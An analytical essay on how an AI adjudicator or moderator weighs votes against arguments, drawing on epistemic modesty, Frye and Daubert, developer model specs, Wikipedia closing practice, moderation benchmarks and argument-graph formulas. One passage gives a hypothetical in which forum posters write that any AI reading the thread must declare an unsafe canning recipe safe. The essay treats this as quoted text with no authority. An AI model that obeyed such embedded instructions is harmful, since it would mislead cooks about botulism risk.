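In a hypothetical thread, ten independent posters, each right 60% of the time, split eight to two in favour of a practice. The odds that the majority is right are 1.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 11 to 1. One of the two then posts an argument that shifts the odds towards the minority by a factor of ten, which brings them down to about 1.1 to 1. The argument convinces six newcomers, who vote with the minority, so the thread ends at eight votes each.

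An adjudicator who treats the final count as a tie and then multiplies the odds by ten for the argument will favour the minority by 10 to 1. But if the newcomers knew nothing except the argument, their six votes add no evidence beyond it, and the odds should stay near even. Their votes do add evidence if they had information of their own or could check the argument better than the adjudicator can.

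Votes against an argument need the same care. If the six had sided with the majority, their reasons would matter. If one of them pointed out a flaw, the adjudicator should check whether it is real and, if so, mark the argument down from ten. If all six voted without comment, they may have seen a flaw or may have skipped the post.

Replies usually have timestamps, so an AI can often tell which ones came after the argument. Comment scores usually don't show when each vote was cast, so the AI can do the calculation twice, counting late votes first as new evidence and then as repetition, and check whether the verdict changes. In the thread above it does, so the AI should say the question is open.

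### The case for deferring

An adjudicator that judges only by arguments will sometimes accept a bad one, and several writers think people should defer far more than they do. Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, recommends starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe, and keeping that opinion unless one has unusual information. New evidence can make it reasonable to disagree, but Beckstead wants people to revise their beliefs in ways the coalition would also accept. On this view, a minority's argument can outweigh a consensus, provided that trustworthy people who saw the argument would agree that it does.

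Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further and argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one equally able judge, and should give experts more weight than either. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared every consideration they can think of. Adam still gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, since nothing favours one over the other. Adam and Beatrice know this too, so they should also say 60%.

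Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already summarises what he made of the leaves. If Adam settles on 60% and then moves back up because the leaves look so oak-like, he counts them twice. This would explain why he does better by giving up his own view of them, which otherwise seems odd.

His test for anyone who wants to overrule the experts is to ask what makes that person a better judge. Professional economists all know the simple argument that a newcomer may think settles the case against the minimum wage. Yet a poll of 38 of them found a fairly even split on whether the policy reduces employment among low-skilled workers, so they probably know something the newcomer doesn't. Someone with new evidence should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. If their views barely shift, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked.

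Lewis accepts that this will sometimes suppress a maverick who is right. He thinks mavericks are more often wrong, and that even the people most admired for contrarian judgment do better than chance but are right no more than half the time. He doesn't count cases to support either belief, so both rest on his impression of the record.

An AI that applied Lewis's rule to the canning thread, however, would side with the two, because the relevant experts are food scientists, who agree with them. Deference supports a forum's majority only when its members are the best-informed people available, as they might be on how an obscure program behaves or how an old machine sounds just before it fails.

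Choosing whom to defer to can also require the judgment that deference was meant to replace. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To pick the right group, the person would have had to see that the question was really about physics.

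For such cases, Lewis suggests a compromise that suits an AI adjudicator well. A person can work out for themselves how the considerations fit together but take the experts' word for how strong each one is. In the canning thread, an AI could see on its own that long use without illness doesn't answer a claim about acidity, then rely on microbiologists for the danger threshold of pH 4.6.

### What widespread deference costs

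If everyone defers, the consensus no longer contains the independent judgments that made it worth deferring to. Lewis gives a small example. Beatrice's own judgment is 40%, but she tells people 60% because she has already moved towards Adam's 80%. Charlie, whose own judgment is also 40%, averages the three figures he knows and gets 60%. The average of the three original judgments is only about 53%, and Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

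In the forum discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader describes unpublished simulations in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight. Each guess combines the person's own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more people rely on that average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. This also follows from the algebra. If everyone after the first person bases 80% of their guess on the running average, the first person's observation still makes up about 43% of the crowd's average after a hundred guesses, and that average is only about as accurate as the average of five independent guesses.

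Lewis's remedy is to separate a person's own assessment of the evidence from what they believe after taking everyone else's opinions into account. The first is the useful one to publish. An AI system could do the same by stating its assessment of the argument separately from its overall verdict. A reader, or another AI, could then combine that assessment with other opinions without counting those opinions twice.

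Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, accept views like his, so a consistently modest person should apparently give modesty up. He exempts rules about modesty, which he concedes is inelegant, and points out that milder views face a similar problem.

### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Lewis's tree example is part of a wider debate in philosophy about peer disagreement, where two equally able people with the same evidence reach different answers. In a standard case, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think each friend should become much less confident until they have redone the sum.

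Philosophers who want the friends to give both answers equal weight often rely on a principle of independence, under which a person deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees should set aside the reasoning that led to their own answer. Otherwise the friend who got $43 could reason that $45 is wrong, so the other friend must have made a mistake and there is no need to reconsider. Opponents object that the principle ignores evidence. They argue that if the first friend calculated correctly, the calculation itself supports $43 and should count for more than an incorrect one.

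An AI adjudicating between the friends can often do the sum on paper, after which their reliability hardly matters. Where it can't check so cleanly, the principle guards against another kind of double counting. An AI might find the minority's argument convincing, infer that the fourteen who reject it must be poor judges, and ignore their votes. It would then have used the argument twice, once to support the claim and again to remove the evidence against it. If the argument favours the minority by 10 to 1 and the count favours the majority by 130 to 1, the AI would arrive at odds of 10 to 1 for the minority, when the correct odds are 13 to 1 for the majority.

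The AI may still discount the fourteen for reasons that don't depend on who is right, such as signs that they copied one another or the weakness of clean records as evidence.

How much an adjudicator should trust its own standards may also depend on whether it works alone. Many philosophers hold that a rational person must regard their own standards as among the most reliable available to them. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, argues that people with limited abilities can rationally be more modest than this when they cooperate, as jurors do. An AI that contributes one opinion to a panel is in a similar position, but an AI that gives its verdict directly to the public has nobody to catch its mistakes.

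### Frye and Daubert

US courts have faced a similar choice over which scientific testimony a jury may hear. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court made general acceptance among specialists in the field the standard for admitting such testimony. It refused to admit an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure because the method had not gained that acceptance.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced Frye's test in federal courts. Judges now had to decide whether an expert's method was reliable. They could consider whether anyone had tested it, whether it had passed peer review, how often it gave wrong answers and what standards governed its use. General acceptance was still one consideration. Some states, including New York, kept the older test.

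The families who won that ruling later lost their case. They blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects, and their experts disagreed with the published studies of its use in pregnancy. The appeals court applied the new standard and excluded those experts again. Under Daubert, judges must examine an unpopular method on its merits, and the experts' method failed that examination. Most judges have no scientific training, and Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, objected to asking them to become "amateur scientists".

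### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closer to Daubert than to Frye, since Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. But it doesn't want false balance, and where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority on our vision for Claude", but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it.

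These instructions leave the AI to decide when a question is genuinely contested. If two posters have the better argument and fourteen disagree, the AI could call the evidence clear or the question contested. The constitution doesn't specify how much disagreement, or whose, should make a question count as contested.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI presents the new version as built around five values and hopes that models will use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. Two of the values bear on disputes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

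*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what a person "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should point out consequences the person has overlooked and leave the decision to them. The passage is about people's wishes and choices, so it doesn't require a model to accept a majority's mistake about acidity. An assistant can tell a cook that the recipe is unreliable and still let the cook decide what to do with the jars.

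OpenAI's rules about instructions also affect how a model should read a thread. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) gave quoted text no authority to direct the model, and Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the latest version. So if fourteen posters write that any AI reading the thread must declare the recipe safe, the model should not treat this as a command. It may still treat their experience as evidence, but the order of authority doesn't determine how much that evidence should count.

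Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what OpenAI wants "in actually difficult cases". One such case is a strong argument against a large majority when nobody can measure how independently the majority's members formed their views.

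## Moderation and other questions a community may settle for itself

Some disputes have no answer until somebody decides. If a canning forum has to pick a day for its weekly recipe thread, and its members have agreed to settle such things by vote, fourteen votes for Sunday make Sunday the day rather than show that it was already the correct choice.

An adjudicator should treat this kind of count differently from a count about facts. Ten members who all copied a friend's opinion still have ten votes, so the adjudicator shouldn't discount them for being correlated. A clever argument for Monday may persuade members before the vote, but an AI that finds it convincing can't declare Monday the winner if they choose another day. Fake accounts also do more damage here, because an acidity test posted from a fake account might still be accurate, while a vote from one is worth nothing because it doesn't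 represent a real member.

### What a vote can settle

House rules, such as how many photos a post may include or whether politics is off topic, are the clearest case. A forum may also have to decide how to share something scarce, like the one pinned slot at the top of its page. On matters of taste, though, members can usually choose for themselves. If nine of sixteen posters think lemon juice spoils the flavour, the other seven haven't made a mistake and can go on adding it. The majority's taste needs to prevail only where everyone has to share the result, as with a single sauce recipe for the forum's printed cookbook.

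A vote depends on earlier decisions about who counts as a member and how large a majority is enough. A rule may also have been made without a vote. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, filed with the state of California, describes moderators as the people who set and enforce the rules of each subreddit (a Reddit community). An AI that reads a subreddit's rule can assume that it is in force, but not that most members support it.

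Reddit also enforces a sitewide policy, and a community's vote can't override that policy or the law. A forum has no right to post a pirated cookbook, even if every member agrees. Other limits are harder to apply. A rule may most harm people who had no vote, or a member whom the moderators wrongly accuse and who needs a way to respond.

A proposed rule may also contain a factual claim. "Allow this recipe, because it is safe" combines a proposal with a claim about botulism, and the members have authority only over the proposal. An AI can look for such claims by asking whether supporters would still want the rule if the facts were different.

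### Whether to allow untested recipes

The posters in the canning thread split fourteen to two over whether the old recipe was safe, not over whether the forum should allow untested recipes. One of the fourteen might trust the old recipe and still want the forum to stick to tested ones, and one of the two might prefer a warning label to a ban. If an AI moderator counted the fourteen as votes for allowing untested recipes, it would be attributing to the forum a decision its members had not made.

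If the members hold a vote, an assistant can help by stating the tested limit first, so that nobody votes believing that long use has shown the recipe to be reliable. The members can then choose between banning untested recipes and labelling them. A ban would remove some sound recipes that nobody has tested. A label would keep them, but some cooks will ignore it, and the guests who eat the food will never see it. Those guests have no vote, which is a good reason to require at least a warning.

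If the members choose the label, an AI moderator should leave labelled recipes up, even if the case for a ban seemed stronger. But a vote to label a recipe "tested" doesn't make the label accurate. The forum also shouldn't use a rule against scaremongering to delete a polite post about pH 4.6. Members may regulate tone, but an AI that removed the post for its content would be letting the majority settle the safety question. The AI should pass the case to a human moderator and continue to give the tested limit to any cook who asks.

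### Wikipedia's decisions on AI-written text

English Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-written text in March 2026. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the count as 40 to 2, citing the news site 404 Media. Wikipedia's earlier large language model policy proposal was milder. It would have let editors use a model's text if they checked it by hand and disclosed the model, but it never gained consensus.

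Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still accept suggested refinements to their own prose after reviewing them, and translations have separate guidance. The stated reason for the prohibition is that model-written text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, a factual claim that better models could make less true. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care about humans writing their content, a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. An AI could reasonably dispute the first reason with new evidence, but it has no comparable way to show that editors are wrong to want a human-written encyclopedia.

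German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban AI-generated content in a formal vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) notes that repeat offenders can be permanently blocked. Fully checked translations, spelling and grammar corrections, and AI-assisted research are still allowed.

Opponents wanted a two-thirds majority for so large a change, according to heise's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*. The ban received 65.8% support and would have passed two-thirds if three opponents had switched sides. It took effect anyway. *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), by Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that supports the German-language project, calls the majority clear. An AI asked whether German Wikipedia bans AI-written text should therefore say yes.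 If asked whether editors agree on the ban, it should add that about a third of voters opposed it.

Some opponents argued that the quality of a text should matter more than how someone produced it. The voters were entitled to reject that view. Others objected that nobody can detect AI writing reliably enough to prove a violation, and the 208 votes have no bearing on whether that is true. The German policy partly reflects this concern, since it instructs administrators not to block anyone in doubtful cases. The English guideline likewise requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions.

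These safeguards may not be enough for someone facing an accusation. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a thread on the forum of the software maker Discourse, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text, followed by complaints that have so far had no result. This is one person's account of an unresolved dispute, but it shows why people accused of breaking a rule need a fair hearing even when a large majority supports the rule.

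Other communities can reasonably choose differently. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, held a ranked ballot in August, and voters preferred allowing AI-assisted contributions with conditions to banning them, by 273 to 111 (Debian, 2026). Software and encyclopedia articles have different users and different checks, so neither project's preference is evidence that the other made a mistake.

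### Giving a model the written rules

The most direct way to give an AI moderation tool a community's standard is to supply the text. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, a developer provides a written policy, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks it. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. That suits a forum whose members may vote for a new policy next month.

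Reddit is testing a tool called Rules Hub that uses AI to enforce community rules. Moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes a post, according to Social Media Today. Android Authority (2026) reports that moderators from more than 700 communities are testing the tool and can try a rule on old posts before switching it on. Reddit doesn't yet consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

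Models still often misapply written policies. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger safeguard model gave the reference answer on every supplied policy in 46.3% of cases, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking did so in 43.2%. The test is strict, since a model that judged each of five unrelated policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. TechInformed reports that OpenAI also lists as a limitation that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

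Written rules leave a lot out. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that ChatGPT predicted moderation decisions no better with a subreddit's rules than with only the subreddit's name. For the more specific rules, the official text often wasn't enough to infer the criteria that moderators applied.

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, covering 2,885 rules from 1,989 Reddit communities in nine languages. A model is given a comment and has to pick the broken rule from a list or answer that no rule was broken. Each comment that broke a rule is paired with an acceptable one from the same discussion, so always answering "no rule broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Models recognised common rules, such as those on civility and self-promotion, more easily than local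 norms.

When given only the comment, GPT-5.2 named the correct rule for 40.9% of violations and cleared 69.2% of acceptable comments. At those rates, on a forum where 50 of every 1,000 comments break a rule, it would correctly identify about 20 violations and raise about 290 false alarms per 1,000 comments. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the test's acceptable comments all came from discussions in which someone else had broken a rule. Even so, letting such a tool delete posts unsupervised would be unwise.

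These tests also accept only one reading of each rule. If seven moderators think a joke is uncivil and five don't, a majority label records a violation and leaves out the disagreement. The five may have voted for the civility rule with their own reading of it in mind.

### Learning from past decisions

A tool can also learn what a rule means from cases that moderators have already decided. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this on PluRule comments from six large subreddits. The two models tested, Jev and Laya, return a choice and a probability instead of written text. Each model first received only the rules, then the rules with the five most similar earlier comments and the decisions on them.

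| Model and information | Correct overall | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, rules only | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Laya, rules only | 38.1% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Laya, rules and past decisions | 36.7% | 5.4% | 67.9% |

The examples helped Jev recognise violations without making it noticeably more likely to flag acceptable comments, but they barely helped Laya. Jev's improvement was smaller across the wider range of communities in PluRule's test set, from 48.4% to 53.6%.

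Jev's confidence helped somewhat in deciding which cases to send to people. With past decisions available, its confidence was at least 0.8 on 45% of the comments from the six subreddits, and 79.5% of those answers were correct. A forum that automated only these decisions would still get about one in five of them wrong.

In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained models on decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of communities, and found that the models also worked on communities and rules that weren't in the training data.

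Past decisions are a less settled standard than they look, because moderators disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits. About one action in seven was part of a dispute, in which different moderators took opposing actions. Bots began most of these disputes. In one, a filter for racist terms removed a comment about body fat because the writer had jokingly called themselves a "europoor".

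Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as the right answer. That is sensible for measuring what stayed on the site, but it leaves out the overruled moderator's decision. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who prevailed had on average 51 more days of experience in the role. A model trained on final outcomes therefore learns, to a small extent, to favor the decisions of more experienced moderators, and it may not learn what most moderators think, let alone most members.

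The researchers gave six language models each subreddit's description and rules and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.5. A newer model might do better, but no model can score highly against a single final label if the moderators would split again on the same comment.

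Votes from ordinary members seem a more democratic source. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the comments that 15 subreddits valued, using 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017. It counted a comment as valued if its score was in its community's top 5%, and compared it with comments from the bottom 70%. GPT-4o, the best model working from instructions alone, scored 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained separately on each community averaged 0.74.

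With basic instructions, the language models missed more than 80% of the valued comments, often because their appeal came from an inside joke or a personal experience. The wording of the task may have contributed, since the models were asked whether a comment belonged to the top 5%, while half the test comments did. A model that took the phrase literally would select too few.

Net scores also hide disagreement. A score of 50 can mean 50 people in favour and nobody against, or 400 in favour and 350 against. In a factual dispute, a correct minority may get few upvotes simply because it is small. A forum could reasonably use predicted approval to choose jokes for its front page, but using it to filter posts about food safety would hide warnings like the one about acidity.

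### Choosing a jury

Averaged labels can be especially unfair to people who speak differently from most of the annotators. In an invented example, 100 people label a comment written in a minority dialect that ten of them speak. Fifty-four of the other ninety call the comment offensive, and so does one of the ten speakers. The training label is therefore "offensive", by 55 votes to 45, although nine of the ten people who know the dialect best see nothing wrong with the comment.

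Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier studies in which toxicity classifiers inherited annotators' biases and gave disproportionate scores to dialectal language. A test of agreement with past moderators can miss this problem, because a model that copied a community's prejudice would score well. To detect it, testers would need to report false alarms separately for each dialect and compare the model's judgments with those of the dialect's speakers.

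In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which a model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment. Whoever runs the system chooses a jury, for instance six dialect speakers and six others, and the system combines the jurors' predicted labels. In the example above, such a jury would on average cast 4.2 of its 12 votes for "offensive", and the comment would stay up.

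The method doesn't determine who should be on the jury. With one speaker and eleven others, the expected count rises to 6.7 and the comment probably comes down. A community could vote on the jury's make-up, but then the majority would decide how much the minority counts, so it makes sense to guarantee some seats for the people affected by a rule. Predictions for a small group also need enough real answers from its members. *PluriHarms*, a recent collection of judgments about AI harms, gathered 15,000 ratings on just 150 prompts so that researchers could study disagreement directly.

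A simulated jury can help moderators notice that a comment divides people, and it can apply a rule that the members have already passed, but it can't pass a rule for them. If the canning forum is deciding whether to allow untested recipes, a prediction that its members would vote yes doesn't give anyone permission to post such recipes.

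## Closing a discussion by the strength of its arguments

German Wikipedia settled its rule on AI text with a formal vote. On English Wikipedia, editors more often debate a question and state their preferences, and then a closer who took no part in the discussion decides the outcome. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, closers should treat the quality of an argument as "more important than whether it represents a minority or a majority view". Closers have worked to that standard in hundreds of thousands of public discussions, so their record gives some idea of how closely people follow it.

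### What a closer does

Before closing a discussion, an editor first has to ask whether they can be neutral. Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions* recommends that editors who want a particular outcome join the discussion instead of closing it. Deletion discussions, in which editors decide whether to keep an article, normally run for at least seven days. The closer then reads every comment, the cited policies and any linked earlier discussions, and sometimes checks the sources.

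Next, the closer decides which arguments to discard. Wikipedia's information page on closing discussions lists those that contradict established policy, rest only on personal opinion, are logically fallacious or show no understanding of the issue. Closers also give little or no weight to sock puppets (extra accounts run by one person), accounts that exist only for the dispute, and people recruited to support one side. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) quotes a rule that lets editors strike or collapse comments that are obviously AI-generated.

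According to the essay, a closer considers comments that say only "per previous editor" after the more substantial ones, because their writers may not have thought much about the question and "an argument is not made stronger by another editor repeating it". But sensible people may write one line because a single argument settles the matter, or because a proposal is too absurd to deserve more. A closer who ignored such comments could overturn a majority that was right.

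The closer weighs the remaining arguments mainly by how well they fit Wikipedia's rules. An argument based on the core of a major policy counts for more than one based on a style guideline, and an argument that someone has answered well counts for less. Writing "strong oppose" instead of "oppose" adds no weight, because if it did, everyone would write it.

Numbers are a secondary guide. The essay's very rough rule is that between 30% and 70% support means "no consensus", and the arguments matter more as a result nears either boundary. Numbers are most useful where a policy needs interpreting. If two sides rely on different policies, the closer is supposed to go with the view held by the larger number of responsible editors, not personally pick the better policy.

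Finally, the closer explains the result. A good explanation acknowledges the losing side's arguments and shows why they lost, especially if the outcome differs from what a head count would suggest. Anyone who disagrees can raise it with the closer and then ask other editors for a review. Those editors judge whether the closer read the discussion properly, and nobody may use the review to reargue the original dispute.

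Suppose nine editors want to delete an article about a defunct jar company and four want to keep it. Two of the nine accounts are one person's sock puppets, which leaves seven against four. Four of the seven say that no independent source has covered the company, and the other three write "per above". On the sixth day, someone links to two long newspaper features about it. These contradict the only argument for deletion, but the seven voted before seeing them, so the closer should probably leave the discussion open for replies. If nobody finds anything wrong with the features, the closer has good grounds to keep the article. If they turn out to be reprinted press releases, the argument for deletion still holds.

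When a discussion ends without consensus, the default outcome depends on what is at stake. An article nominated for deletion normally stays. Editors often remove disputed material about a living person, and they must remove suspected copyright violations immediately. An AI judging a dispute could likewise choose its default by considering which mistake would do more harm.

A closer determines what a community decided under its own rules, so an AI answering a factual question should not copy the closer's idea of a strong argument. If a member of the canning forum carefully measured the acidity of fifty jars, those measurements would be evidence about the recipe, but a Wikipedia closer would have to disregard them because policy bars original research from articles. Closers also normally avoid arguments that no participant made, whereas an assistant advising a cook should look for them.

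### Picking winners or counting heads

In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects that closers pick winners. He says consensus originally meant agreement on how an article should represent competing views fairly, but now means declaring one view the winner. He would limit consensus to editorial questions. Editors could settle how to describe the competing views on where COVID-19 came from, for example, but not which is correct.

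The advice to closers partly answers Sanger's complaint. It calls the closer's role "descriptive, not prescriptive", and a closer who puts their own reasoning above the participants' has cast a "supervote", which other editors can challenge. That answers the charge that the closer picks the winner, but Sanger also objects to the community picking one. Some questions, however, leave little room for compromise. Editors must keep an article or delete it, unless they choose an option such as merging it into another. Describing views fairly also requires judging how much space each deserves. An article that gave untested canning recipes as much space as tested ones would mislead readers, even if it declared no winner.

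Other critics could make the opposite complaint, that closers merely count votes. *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) covers English Wikipedia's deletion discussions from 2005 to 2018. Apart from ties, closers followed the majority 94.8% of the time. They almost never overruled a majority of two or more votes for deletion, or of four or more for keeping. A model given only the vote tallies predicted outcomes about as well as one also given the text.

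Frequent agreement between closers and the majority doesn't prove that closers count votes. If most editors know the policies, the side with the better policy argument will usually attract more votes, so a closer who never looked at the tally would still agree with it most of the time. Cases in which a minority had the better argument are more informative, but the overall rate of agreement is weak evidence of how closers decide them.

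Chinese Wikipedia provides some evidence that outcomes depend on who closes the discussion. In *Who Decides What Stays and Why?*, Gao and Ji (2026) examined 47,030 deletion cases from 2020 to 2024, of which 5,920 had at least two identifiable votes. In those 5,920, closers matched the majority 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the year, and chose a different outcome in 4% to 13%. The rest had no clear majority or ended without consensus. The two most active closers each overrode about 7% of majorities, but one did so mostly to delete articles and the other mostly to keep them. This difference may reflect the kinds of cases they took on or their personal judgment.

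One closer made 89.9% of the substantive decisions in 2023, at about 17 a day, so that person's leanings could affect the whole site. An AI that closed many discussions would raise the same concern. More than a quarter of the deletions had no stated reason, so other editors cannot tell whether the closer weighed the arguments or counted the votes.

### Computing a verdict from an argument graph

A written explanation may not describe how someone reached a decision, because both people and language models can choose an outcome first and justify it afterwards. An argument graph can avoid this problem. It shows which arguments support or attack which others, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from the graph.

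Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a starting strength between 0 and 1. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5. A formula then uses the arguments to raise or lower the claim's strength, and a reader can trace exactly which arguments changed it. The verdict can still be wrong, because a model chose the arguments and their starting strengths.

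Their formula, DF-QuAD, dates from 2016. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters into one number, S, and those of all the attackers into another, A:

S = 1 − (1 − s<sub>1</sub>)(1 − s<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − s<sub>n</sub>)

A = 1 − (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)(1 − a<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − a<sub>m</sub>)

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the strengths of the individual supporters and a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub> those of the attackers. If the claim starts at strength b, its final strength is

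b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A, and

b − b(A − S) if A is larger.

Suppose the claim is that the canning recipe is safe. One attacking argument, from tested acidity limits, has a strength of 0.8, and three supporting posts that say "we have always used it" have a strength of 0.3 each. Then A is 0.8 and S is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 0.657. The claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.143, or about 0.43, slightly against the recipe. With five such posts, S rises to 0.832 and the claim ends at about 0.52, slightly in favour, so two more posts reverse the verdict without adding a new reason.

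The table extends this to all fourteen posters and adds a second formula, quadratic energy. This formula subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total strength to get z, then moves the claim's strength towards 1 if z is positive or towards 0 if z is negative, by z²/(1 + z²) of the distance.

| Supporting posts (0.3 each) against one attack (0.8) | Claim's strength under DF-QuAD | Claim's strength under quadratic energy |
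|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

DF-QuAD limits the effect of repeated weak posts. S can't exceed 1 however many there are, so the claim can't score above 0.6 while the attack stands at 0.8. Freedman and colleagues call a claim true at two thirds or above, false at one third or below, and uncertain in between, so fourteen repetitions would leave the claim that the recipe is safe at "uncertain" at best. Quadratic energy has no such limit and would rate the same claim as nearly certain.

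Other formulas explicitly favour either the number of attackers or their quality, and *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes one of each. A developer who picks a formula is therefore partly deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much a head count should matter.

### Merging repeated arguments

The obvious fix is to merge duplicates. If the fourteen posts become one argument with a strength of 0.3, DF-QuAD puts the claim at 0.25, which counts as false. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with arguments that AI models generate. It adds a new argument to the graph only if its text differs enough from what is already there, partly because near-duplicates can push strengths to their limits.

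Similar wording is an imperfect sign of duplication, however, because differently worded posts may repeat the same old cookbook and nearly identical ones may report separate laboratory tests. If five people had each tested the recipe independently, merging their results would discard evidence and could overturn a majority that was right. It would be better to merge arguments by the source of their information, as with correlated opinions, although the source often isn't clear from the thread.

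A good reply can also deal with repetition in a graph. Someone might point out that nearly everyone would have a clean record even if the recipe were unreliable. If that reply has a strength of 0.9 and attacks all fourteen posts, each drops from 0.3 to 0.03, and the claim ends at about 0.27 without any merging. But if the system links the reply only to the post it appeared under, the claim stays at about 0.60. People in a real thread reply to one post at a time, so the software that builds the graph has to detect that the same answer applies to the other thirteen.

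### Testing graphs on six kinds of debate

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested whether such graphs help models judge discussions. They compiled 2,186 true-or-false questions from six datasets. Some questions ask whether a reply on the Reddit forum r/changemyview changed the original poster's mind, or whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court. Others ask which side won debates on DebateArt and in a Chinese collection called CEDAR, or which side gained more audience support in the Intelligence Squared (IQ2) debates. The rest ask how Wikipedia deletion discussions ended. The researchers removed explicit announcements of the outcome from the text.

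Their graph starts with one argument per speaker for or against the proposed outcome, which a language model writes after reading that person's comments. In a second round, the model writes two more arguments per speaker, one supporting and one attacking an argument from the first round. It separately scores how sound each argument is and how well it bears on its target, and DF-QuAD combines the scores. The proposed outcome starts at a probability given by a second model, Perplexity's Decider, rather than at 0.5. Decider reads the discussion directly and returns a score instead of text.

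| How the verdict was reached | Correct on all 2,186 questions | Correct on the 500 Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier graph method (ArgLLM) | 64.64% | 83.6% |
| Counting speakers' stances | 71.82% | not reported |
| Asking a language model directly | 74.38% | 97.4% |
| Asking the Decider model directly | 76.99% | 97.8% |
| Best graph method | 78.41% | 97.8% |

The best graph method outperformed counting by about 6.6 percentage points and asking the language model directly by about 4. Counting was a weak baseline, though, because it tallied positions that a model wrote on the speakers' behalf, not actual votes.

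The gain over the Decider's own first verdict was only 1.42 points, or 31 questions out of 2,186. When the researchers started the graph at a neutral 0.5 instead, it scored 74.75%, less than the Decider scored without a graph. Much of the method's success therefore comes from its starting point. The formula did contribute something, because a language model given the same graph, scores and starting probability reached only 75.07% when it made its own decision.

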